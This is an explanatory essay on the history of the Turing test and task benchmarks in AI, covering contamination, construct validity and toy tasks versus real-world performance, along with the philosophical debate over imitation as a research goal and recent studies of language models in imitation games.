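# From imitation tests to task benchmarks in AI, and the trade-off between toy tasks and real-world validity

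## Imitation games, benchmarks and toy tasks explained

Since 1950, people have proposed two broad ways to judge how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. The first is the imitation test, which a machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. The best-known example is the Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing. The second is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks became the field's usual measure of progress, and many use simplified tasks. Researchers still disagree about how well success on such tasks shows what a system can do unaided in places nobody has prepared for it.

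### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. The first version involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and exchanges typed messages with them so that C can't identify them by voice. C must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. Turing thought B's best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, although A can also claim to be the woman.

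Then a machine takes A's part. Turing replaced the original question with whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The all-human game is therefore the baseline. Suppose that men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100. A machine that did the same would have matched them, even though the interrogator was right more often than not.

Read literally, this version has the machine pretending to be a woman. But later in the same paper Turing gave B's part to a man, and in a broadcast two years afterwards he described a machine that pretends to be a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, concluded that Turing probably never meant the machine to impersonate a woman, and that he included the man-woman game as a way to score the machine. The version now standard ignores gender. A judge converses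 with one human and one machine and says which is the human. Researchers now usually test whether judges do better than chance, which is 50 per cent, instead of comparing the machine's success with a man's success at passing for a woman.

A recent Finnish experiment shows how such a test works. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people each judge one game against ChatGPT 5.2, a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text of its own). The judge typed a question, saw a human's answer and the model's answer side by side, picked the human and gave a confidence rating. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 counted as undecided. The score is the number right minus the number wrong, divided by the total, which gives (17 − 16) / 36, or about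 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The researchers had announced beforehand that the model would pass if this score did not differ significantly from zero, so it passed. But with only 36 games, the results are compatible with a true score anywhere from about −0.3 to about 0.36 (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so the judges could have had a modest ability to spot the machine that the experiment was too small to detect.

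Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since mistaken this guess about computing around the year 2000 for a pass mark. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time is still telling human from machine much better than chance, and the score on the Finnish scale would be 0.4.

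The confusion had public consequences in 2014, when Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a contest at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human, and Warwick, treating 30 per cent as the threshold, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. In *AI Evaluation*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016) judged the result not significantly different from those of earlier contests and called the publicity "preposterous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two questions that the announcement conflated. Running enough games can settle the empirical question of whether Turing's forecast has come true, but not the conceptual question of whether a machine that fulfils it has any degree of thought or intelligence.

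### A benchmark in miniature

Suppose researchers want a program that can look at a photograph of a tower of toy blocks and predict whether the tower will stay up when the builder lets go. This prediction is the program's task. The researchers photograph 1,000 towers and note which ones fell. The program learns from 800 of the photographs and their answers, which form the training set. The other 200 form the test set, which the researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. They also need a metric, a rule that turns the program's answers into a number. Here the metric is accuracy, the share of test photographs the program gets right. If it gets 170 of the 200 right, it scores 85 per cent.

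Whether 85 per cent is good depends on what a trivial method would score. If 120 of the 200 test towers stayed up, a program that always predicted "stays up" would score 60 per cent.

The researchers hold back the test set because a program could memorise the 800 training photographs and answer perfectly on those without learning anything useful about towers. If test questions or answers get into the training data, the benchmark has a contamination problem, and a high score may reflect memory. If all the leading programs score 99 per cent after some years, the benchmark has reached saturation and no longer separates them. If many teams work on the same photographs with the same metric and a neutral party does the scoring, researchers call this the common task method.

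Hernández-Orallo gives the general form of a benchmark score as an average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system under test and M is the set of problems. R(π, μ) is the system's result on one problem μ, and E stands for the expected result, since results may vary between attempts. The weight p(μ) determines how much each problem counts, and the sum runs over every problem in M. In the tower example, each photograph has a weight of 1/200. The score depends heavily on how people choose M and p. If nearly all the test photographs show towers of two blocks, a program that fails on towers of five can still score well.

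An average can also hide rare disasters. Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case performance, the lowest expected result on any problem in M, as an alternative, and it may matter more for a machine that works near people. He also warns that developers can fit their systems to the particular problems in a small, public benchmark. In the extreme case, known as the "big switch", a program merely recognises which problem it is facing and returns a ready-made solution. He thought that such benchmarks in a way evaluate the researchers rather than their systems.

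### Stacking blocks in three places

Now replace the photographs with a robot arm that has to stack three blocks.

A toy task is a problem that researchers have deliberately simplified by removing most real-world complications. One example is stacking blocks in a simulator where the control program receives the exact position of every block, the blocks are identical, and the gripper never slips. Researchers can run thousands of attempts overnight, and when the tower falls they know the plan was at fault, because the simulator rules out position errors, differences between blocks, and slips.

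A laboratory setup has a physical arm and a camera that slightly misjudges distances, and the blocks sometimes slide. But the table, lighting and blocks are the same every day, and an engineer resets everything after a failure.

The robot is in a stranger's kitchen with no engineer present. Someone asks it to stack the blocks on the shelf and leaves the room. One block is under a tea towel, and another is sticky with jam. A vase is on the shelf where the tower should go, and the robot has to work out whether it may move the vase.

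In an invented example, the robot succeeds in 98 per cent of attempts in the simulator, 80 per cent in the laboratory and 30 per cent in kitchens. Transfer is the degree to which performance on a test carries over to other data, places or work, and here it is poor. One likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it later encounters. The simulator, unlike the kitchens, contained no jam or tea towels. The simulator can still help a buyer choose between robots. If robot P beats robot Q in both the simulator and kitchens, the ranking has carried over even though the percentages have not.

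Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The program's 98 per cent score is good evidence that it can put moves in the right order when it knows where the blocks are. The score is nearly worthless as a measure of dexterity, since a gripper that never slips requires none. Whether a score is valid therefore depends on what it is said to measure, and much of the argument about benchmarks is about that description. In terms Hernández-Orallo takes from psychology, a task is an instrument, while an ability is a construct, a property that testers have to infer from what they observe. He adds that an ability may be necessary for a task without being enough for it, as spatial ability is for driving a car. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, his later work for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, proposed describing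 AI systems by 14 abilities and suggested that a system may have some of them without the others. If so, evidence that a machine has one of them is weak evidence that it has the rest.

The kitchen robot is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or a body. A program that books flights through a web browser is also an agent. To work in the kitchen, the robot needs open-world autonomy, which is the ability to pursue a goal without help where nobody can list beforehand all the situations that may arise. A robot that calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck lacks this ability, although it may work in an open world. A robot that sorts boxes of known sizes in a sealed warehouse doesn't demonstrate it either, even if it needs no help, because the situations it meets there can be listed beforehand.

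Open-world autonomy is hard to benchmark because the formula above averages over a set of problems M, and no one can list all the problems a robot might meet in a stranger's kitchen. A tester can report results from fifty kitchens, but must then argue that those fifty resemble the ones the robot will meet next. Some researchers instead use open-world evaluation, in which they test an agent on one or a few long real-world tasks and judge the results mainly by studying closely what it did. Hernández-Orallo identified the underlying difficulty in 2016, when he proposed defining AI as the science and engineering of machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for, and observed that the field's task-based tests did not fit this definition.

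Turing described a similar choice at the end of his paper, where he asked which activities a machine should learn first. He wrote that many people favoured something very abstract, such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, much as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

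### Hernández-Orallo's three kinds of evaluation

For tests that look only at a system's behaviour, and not at its code, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes three kinds:

- **Human discrimination.** People do the judging, or serve as the comparison, or both. The Turing test belongs here. So does BotPrize, a contest in which people playing a shooting game used a special "judging gun" to mark which of the other players they took for programs.
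- **Problem benchmarks.** The system faces a collection of problems, as in the tower example. A much-used case is the UCI repository, a public store of datasets on which researchers compare learning programs.
- **Peer confrontation.** Systems play against each other, at chess, poker or robot football. Results depend on the opposition, so a win in a weak field means little. Rating systems such as chess's Elo numbers make results from different tournaments easier to compare, provided that some players appear in both.

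The classification groups tests by where their standard comes from, regardless of how realistic they are. Hernández-Orallo counts driverless-car races on real ground as problem benchmarks, and a simulated robot stacking simulated blocks would also count as one. A field can therefore replace imitation with scored tasks and still have to settle how well toy tasks reflect real conditions.

### From 1950 to 2026

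Few AI researchers ever tried to build a machine that would pass an imitation test, so it is in one sense misleading to say that such tests "gave way" to benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo notes that human discrimination is not very usual in AI, apart from the Turing test and its variants. Often there was no earlier test for scored tasks to replace. He cites a count of papers at a conference on AI and law, which found that more than 60 per cent contained no evaluation of any kind in 1987, compared with 20 per cent in 2011. Turing's game had offered a picture of success, but researchers came to measure progress by scores on specific tasks, which they could compare from one year to the next.

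The main dates are these:

- **1950:** Turing publishes his account of the imitation game.
- **1966:** The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum describes ELIZA, a chatbot that follows simple rules and nonetheless strikes some users as intelligent.
- **Around 1970:** Researchers study planning in the blocks world, a simplified tabletop of toy blocks.
- **1991:** The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest modelled on Turing's test, begins.
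- **1997:** IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeats the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **2004 to 2007:** DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds races for driverless vehicles.
- **2010:** Teams start to compete each year on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- **2014:** Warwick announces that Eugene Goostman has passed the Turing test.
- **From about 2023:** Researchers build benchmarks for language-model agents that do software and office work.
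- **2026:** Journals publish large controlled studies in which judges often fail to tell language models from people.

The best known of the 2026 studies appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, and after five minutes of conversation they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. The model had instructions to play a particular character; without them its rate fell to 36 per cent. Ben Bergen, one of the two researchers, raised an issue of construct validity when he said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, not the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

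In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reported 72,191 short imitation tests of 37 AI systems, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests benchmarked imitation on six separate tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours.

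## The case for imitation tests

Defenders of imitation tests mostly care about what a machine would need to imitate a person well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, that nothing could win Turing's game fairly without also being able to do indefinitely many other things that plainly take intelligence. A judge may ask the machine to explain a joke, settle a quarrel between neighbours or say how to get a sofa round a tight corner. On this view, a machine that copes with whatever comes up must have knowledge and reasoning that transfer to nearly everything else, so a short conversation can replace a very long list of separate tests.

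Dennett compared the imitation game to a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Those things don't make a city great, but a city that has them all will almost always have much else. He admitted that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

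Dennett thought Turing had meant the game as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper". Oscar Firschein quoted the passage to an early AI mailing list in *Turing Tests* (1986). He took two conclusions from Dennett's chapter, that the unrestricted test is strong enough if judges use it well and that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

### Passing by memory

The best-known objection comes from another philosopher, Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is unimaginably large but finite. Block imagined programmers who pick out all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would have said, and store them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, chooses one at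 random and types its next line. It repeats this search after every remark. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the cleverness in its answers belongs to the programmers.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His example rules out only systems that replay somebody else's thinking. He thought a machine could be intelligent without working as people do, just as Martians with quite different mental machinery could be.

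In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that such a machine is logically possible but argued that nobody could ever build one. He treated the test as an interactive proof, a method from theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim through repeated random challenges, with a small, calculable chance of error.

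The first step is to get from a few good conversations to a general ability. Suppose a system counts as having the ability if it can respond sensibly in more than a share *a* of all possible conversations. The tester draws *k* conversations at random and passes the system only if it does well in more than a higher share *b* of them. The chance that a system without the ability gets through is then less than

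e^(−ck), where c = (b − a)² / (2(1 − a)).

If *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 3/4, then *c* is 1/16. The chance of a false pass is then below about 1 in 500 after a hundred conversations, and roughly 1 in 10²⁷ after a thousand.

The second step rules out memorising. Every extra bit of information in the judge's remarks doubles the number of conversations that Block's machine has to store. Shieber took an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously raised it to 10²⁰⁰. A lookup table would exceed even that once the conversation passed about 670 bits. English carries around one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Any physical system that reliably passes one-minute tests must therefore compose its answers using something more compact than a lookup table. Shieber wrote that Block is right, but that Dennett may be too.

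Shieber's argument works against lookup tables, but ELIZA didn't need one. It spotted keywords, turned "you" into "I" and fell back on stock questions. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block used ELIZA to argue that a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on how gullible judges are. Shieber's calculation assumes that somebody can tell which replies are sensible and that the tester samples from all possible conversations, but real judges choose their own questions and tend to choose the same ones.

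A more recent defence is that imitation tests are less vulnerable to contamination, because a judge who makes up questions on the spot and follows up on weak answers is much harder to prepare for than a benchmark's fixed questions. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) observed that AI systems often overtake new benchmarks within months. They proposed making the conversation harder instead, with longer games, experienced judges, experts as the human players, and tasks such as building a website. How well this protects against preparation depends on what judges ask, and the most common topic in the researchers' own five-minute games was the weather.

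### Words and bodies

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought conversation covered too little of what people can do. His *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) arranges tests in a hierarchy. Toy models are at the bottom and reproduce one fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. The next level is the "pen-pal" test, which is the usual Turing test, conducted entirely in words. The Total Turing Test also requires a robot to perceive and act in the world so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference. The level above that adds matching internal workings, and the highest requires a match in every detectable respect. Harnad considered these last two levels stricter than necessary.

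Harnad had two main reasons for wanting the test to require a robot. First, there are always more ways to reproduce part of what a system does than all of it, so success on a part leaves more room for the wrong mechanism. Second, words seem to get their meaning from interaction with the things they refer to. Harnad accepted the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" argument against the pen-pal version of the test. In Searle's argument, a person who knows no Chinese could follow written rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding any of them, and a program that only manipulates symbols might be in the same position. Even the Total Turing Test would not prove that a machine has a mind, because nobody can check that from outside.

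Harnad also thought that to pass, a machine would have to match a human for a lifetime, not just an evening. The Loebner Prize reserved a $100,000 gold medal for a version of the test with a robot body. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that nobody ever won it.

Robert French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, had already argued that harder versions of the test are unnecessary because typed questions can probe a person's experience of the world. His "subcognitive" questions test associations that people form over a lifetime without noticing. For example, a judge might ask which of two invented words would make the better name for a breakfast cereal. French expected such questions to expose any computer that had not lived as humans do, and even to reveal physical differences.

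The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. In their own Finnish experiment, judges relied on signs of a body and surroundings in only 14 of 178 judgements, and those judgements were no more accurate than chance.

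### What Turing wanted from the game

Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads the imitation game as a thought experiment and a reply to particular critics. On this account, Turing was at first content to use chess as a test bed. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language, so Turing took up that challenge. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky likewise used his proposal to define the aim of AI and never thought of running it as an actual test. Gonçalves was answering Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and others who had judged the game as a design for a practical experiment.

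Gonçalves also argued that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specially to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". This condition excludes ELIZA and most of the chatbots that entered contests. Gonçalves suggested that the judges were to be ordinary people because experts who can explain a machine's behaviour stop seeing intelligence in it.

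Language models fit this reading better than ELIZA does because they learned from a huge range of text rather than from a script for one game. Gonçalves accepts that they now pass imitation tests, and he sees their success as a discovery that machines can master language by learning from patterns of use. But the passes he has in mind mostly relied on instructions that researchers wrote for the test, which looks much like special coaching.

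### Results with language models

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen released the results of their experiments as a preprint in 2025 and published them in May 2026. They analysed 1,023 three-player games of up to five minutes. GPT-4.5 did better than its human opponents when a persona prompt told it to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, who played 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues report that interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in 41 per cent of its games with a persona, and so took it for the human in the other 59 per cent.

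Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games in supervised rooms, with no time limit, using the older GPT-4-Turbo. Only one interrogator mistook it for the human. They also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, the comparison in Turing's original rules, and the interrogators were right in only 16. By Turing's standard, the machine would have had to fool about 21 of 37 interrogators.

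| Experiment | System | Time limit | Games | Machine taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 1,023 across all systems | 73% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | | 36% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | | 23% |
| UC San Diego, longer games | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 396 across all systems | 59% |
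| | LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | | 56% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo as a student | None | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with a prompt it wrote | None | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 5 minutes | 31 | 29% |

### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games make machines harder to detect. Their interrogators took a median of 12 minutes over the games with a machine, and five minutes split between two chats leaves little time to probe. Rahimov and colleagues point out that a typical conversation in the five-minute study contained about eight messages, four from each side. But LLaMA, the only leading model in both the short and the long UC San Diego games, fooled interrogators equally often in each. This suggests that the fall from 73 to 59 per cent had more to do with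 replacing GPT-4.5 than with the extra ten minutes, although the participants changed too. ChatGPT 5.2 also passed in the Finnish games, which had no time limit. In the New Zealand games, duration did not predict whether interrogators were right, but they made only one error in the games with a machine, which is too few to show a relationship.

The prompts differed greatly. The New Zealand researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at their university, write formally, make frequent grammatical errors, keep to two sentences and rarely ask questions in return. Formal answers with no questions in return are close to what many people expect of a chatbot, so the instructions may have made the model easier to identify.

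Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. The Finnish result is evidence against this, at least for a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions, and it wrote that it should be brief, forget details, show some inconsistency and avoid lists. But the researchers added a requirement to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped.

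The model's age may also matter. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the systems that passed the other three-player tests, and those passes cast doubt on Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result may extend to other language models. Age can't explain everything, though, because systems from one family of models went from passing to failing badly as the set-up changed. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, with a single chat and no human alongside for comparison, judges took GPT-4 with a persona for a person in 54 of 100 games. In another researcher's three-player test, interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten seven-minute games.

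Results also depend on the judges. In New Zealand, the interrogators and human players belonged to the same university, so they could draw on shared local knowledge, and each person played only once. UC San Diego undergraduates did a little better than people recruited online, correctly identifying GPT-4.5 as the machine in 31 per cent of games, compared with 24 per cent, when it was given a persona. Rahimov and colleagues object that participants in the San Diego study played eight rounds, switched between roles and earned no bonus for correct answers, and that their accuracy fell over successive rounds.

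To see how much such conditions matter, Rahimov and colleagues gave the same small model two tests. In two-minute single chats, 18 of 41 participants (44 per cent) recognised it as a machine. In five-minute games with a human alongside, a quiz on the rules and a bonus for judging correctly, 22 of 31 did. They changed all of these conditions at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The short test also had no human partners, so its result partly reflects how willing participants were to say "human".

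### What a pass shows

Interrogators in the UC San Diego games relied mostly on small talk and style, and only occasionally on knowledge or reasoning. The Finnish judges, who were asked to explain their choices, based about a third of their judgements on language, and did worse than chance when they did so. In 23 judgements they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human; two were right, 15 were wrong and the rest were undecided. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but judges used them in only 14 per cent of cases. Segersven and Henttonen concluded that the outcome depends not only on the model but also on the prompt, what the human players share with each other, and how well judges understand current AI.

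Whether GPT-4.5 passed depended only on the persona prompt, which did not teach the model any mathematics or improve its reasoning. If anything, such prompts ask the model to show less ability. The persona in Jones and Bergen's earlier experiment was "pretty bad at math" and not very knowledgeable. If the same model can pass or fail depending on its manner, the test is measuring something other than the breadth of ability that interested Dennett.

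GPT-4.5 doesn't refute Dennett. He claims that a machine that passes the test will have other abilities, and GPT-4.5 has plenty of them whether or not it passes. A system that passed and could do little else would count against him. Rahimov and colleagues' small model comes closest, since it fooled most people for two minutes, but it was caught most of the time in the harder test. Dennett could fairly count that in his favour, along with ELIZA's 23 per cent, which suggests that many judges in the five-minute test were not probing very hard. The risk is that whenever a weak machine passes a test, his defenders will then dismiss the test as a watered-down version.

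To test the argument properly, researchers would need to set the rules in advance, requiring long conversations on any subject and experienced judges who are rewarded for being right. They would enter many systems, including narrow ones trained only to chat like a person, and separately measure how well each system handles a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Dennett's inference would have real support if the systems that passed the conversation test could also do those tasks, and the narrow systems kept failing it. A single narrow system that passed reliably would refute the inference. Experiments so far have measured how often machines fool people, but not whether passing predicts other abilities.

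## The case against imitation as a research goal

Critics of imitation tests object to making imitation the aim of research, though they have mostly accepted that a machine able to imitate a person perfectly would be a great achievement. Much of their evidence came from the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991.

### The 1991 Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum. Shieber (1994), who had been a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee, which Dennett chaired, knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it added two rules. Each player, human or machine, had to discuss a single topic chosen beforehand, and judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile".

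The organisers recruited ten judges with no special knowledge of computing through a newspaper advertisement. Six programs entered. Four people were due to play alongside them, but equipment failures left only two, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line between those they believed were machines and those they believed were people.

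On average, the judges ranked the two humans highest. But five of the ten judged Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", to be human, and it won the $1,500 prize for the best program. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one because they thought no human would know that much about him.

Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA. When a judge ended a remark with "aren't you?", the program swapped the pronoun and returned "aren't i?" in a garbled reply. Because the program's topic was whimsical conversation, a judge could take such an error for whimsy and any lucky answer for wit. The same error would have looked like a breakdown in a conversation about Burgundy wine, another entrant's topic. Shieber called the entry unfalsifiable. After the contest, he asked Weintraub how to unmask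 the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating a question several times, but the rule against trickery forbade both.

Kenneth Colby had earlier used the same trick in PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient, so irrelevant and evasive answers fitted the part. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of an autistic child that never responded and could run on an ordinary typewriter.

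Defenders can fairly say that these were not Turing's rules. Dennett had warned, years before he chaired the committee, that restricting the judges' questions leads people to overrate programs. But Shieber doubted that better rules would have helped. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and because the next one is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee reports little progress, although people studying anatomy and the flight of birds have learned a good deal. In the real contest, Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women".

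Shieber contrasted this with the Kremer prize, which offered £5,000 from 1959 for human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977, using science already understood when the prize began. He concluded that a prize helps when its target lies just beyond current technology, and a full Turing test was far beyond it. He doubted that easier tests would help either, because he thought any test within reach of the machines of the day would be so narrow that entrants could win with engineering tricks. He saw this happening in US military-sponsored contests for programs that processed written messages. He wanted a committee to reward promising ideas instead.

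### Objections to the test itself

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), went further and argued that AI should give up the test even as a distant ideal. They first objected that the test counts finding no difference as success, a design psychology students learn early to avoid because a closer look might have found one. If a judge can't tell machine from human, either the machine is very good or the judge asked the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford cited research finding that American women used a wider range of colour words than men. In Turing's game between a man and a woman, a judge who knows this may catch a man whom another judge would pass. Since researchers may always find more differences, the test has no fixed end point.

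Modern experiments partly answer this objection. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a control, and judges usually caught it, so they could detect at least one machine. GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent is also a clear difference in the machine's favour, not a failure to find one. But catching a program from the 1960s doesn't show that judges could catch a subtler one. And a score far above 50 per cent means that judges could tell the two players apart but mistook the machine for the human, whereas a perfect imitation would score 50. The objection still applies in full to the Finnish experiment, in which the lack of a significant difference over 36 games counted as a pass. Researchers could meet it better by running a larger experiment and stating in advance how small the difference must be, although the result would still hold only for judges like those who took part.

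Hayes and Ford also complained that the game gives no credit for partial success. A man pretending to be a woman would nearly always lose if a tenth of his remarks seemed unfeminine, so a research team that was close to succeeding would get the same result as a beginner. Modern experiments address this by reporting how often a machine passes for human, but that rate depends so heavily on the persona prompt that it is a poor measure of progress towards intelligence.

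The philosopher Blay Whitby called the Turing test a blind alley for AI and added that it gives researchers no direction. A verdict of "machine" doesn't show a programmer whether to work on memory, reasoning or slang, and the only guidance in the test's design is to copy people. In Whitby's history of the field, the test inspired researchers until 1966 and then distracted them from more promising work. Gonçalves points out that Turing's paper ends with a research programme for machines that learn. That programme did offer a good direction, but it came from Turing's ideas about learning rather than from the game.

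The best-known objection to imitation as a research goal is that it rewards deception. To win, a machine has to constantly manage the impression it makes, hide any unusual talents and make its human opponent look mechanical. Hayes and Ford called the result "an artificial con artist". They noted that the Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Gonçalves replies that Turing expected human-like mistakes to arise as a machine learned, without special coaching, and one passage in Turing's paper supports this. But in another passage, which Hayes and Ford pointed out, Turing noted that a machine can pretend to be worse at arithmetic than it is, so the game involved some pretence from the start.

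A related complaint is that the test penalises skill. Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare counted against her, and Hayes and Ford reported that some judges thought long, well-written paragraphs were a sign of a machine. Many programs are useful because they are unlike people. A system that combined AI's best techniques would be far too quick at some things and oddly inept at others, and its engineers would have to hide both for it to pass. Turing's defenders answer that passing was only ever a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. This defends the test as evidence, but a team whose goal is to pass must still slow its machine down.

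Finally, researchers can't easily divide the goal of imitation among themselves. Someone can spend a career studying machine vision without any plan for a machine that converses, and Turing's game leaves vision out. Hayes and Ford thought this goal pushed maturing subfields out of AI and encouraged outsiders to dismiss what remained. In 1994 a writer in *The Atlantic* called traditional AI "a backwater at best", partly because nobody had built a program that could converse convincingly.

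Gonçalves disagrees about the history. He argues that the definition of AI that McCarthy and Minsky took from Turing was loose enough to allow many tasks and techniques. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues showed that imitation can be divided too by running separate tests for six tasks, but these tests are quite different from the single open conversation that Hayes and Ford attacked.

### The comparison with flight

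Hayes and Ford compared the Turing test to an attempt to build an aeroplane by copying birds. Early inventors added beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only flyers they could study and nobody knew which features mattered. The Wright brothers split the problem into parts, such as lift, the ratio of power to weight, and control of pitch and yaw, and solved them one at a time with devices that no bird has. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, through experiments with artificial flyers. People could recognise one in a gull's wing only after this discovery, so giving up imitation also helped to explain birds. Aeroplanes now fly much faster than birds but can't land on a branch, and Hayes and Ford concluded that no aircraft would ever pass a Turing test for flight.

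Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same argument more briefly in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They observe that aeronautical engineers do not define their goal as building machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) told a similar story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. The test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and probably seagulls from anywhere else.

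The comparison with flight is weakest where it assumes that engineers know what they are aiming at. Anyone could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground and whether the pilot could steer it. AI researchers have no agreed account of intelligence, much as French's philosophers have no agreed account of flying and so compare things with seagulls instead. Hayes and Ford themselves accepted that copying nature made sense when people knew almost nothing about how flight worked.

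Language models also complicate the lesson. They learn by predicting text that people have written, which is a kind of imitation, and they can do far more than converse. Hayes and Ford had thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers. But the models' developers copied human writing, not the workings of the brain, and their aim in training the models was not to fool judges. The flight comparison is still a good argument against building machines to pass for people, though a poor one against learning from what people do.

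### Questions that take a human life to answer

French accepted that a machine able to pass an unrestricted test would be intelligent, but objected that the test could only detect human intelligence, because an interrogator could ask "subcognitive" questions, which draw on unconscious associations. His interrogator polls ordinary people the day before, then puts the same questions to both players and identifies as human the one whose answers are closer to the average. She might ask them to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons. She might also time them, because people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". French argued that banning such questions as unfair wouldn't help, because innocent-looking questions draw on the same associations and nobody can separate the two kinds.

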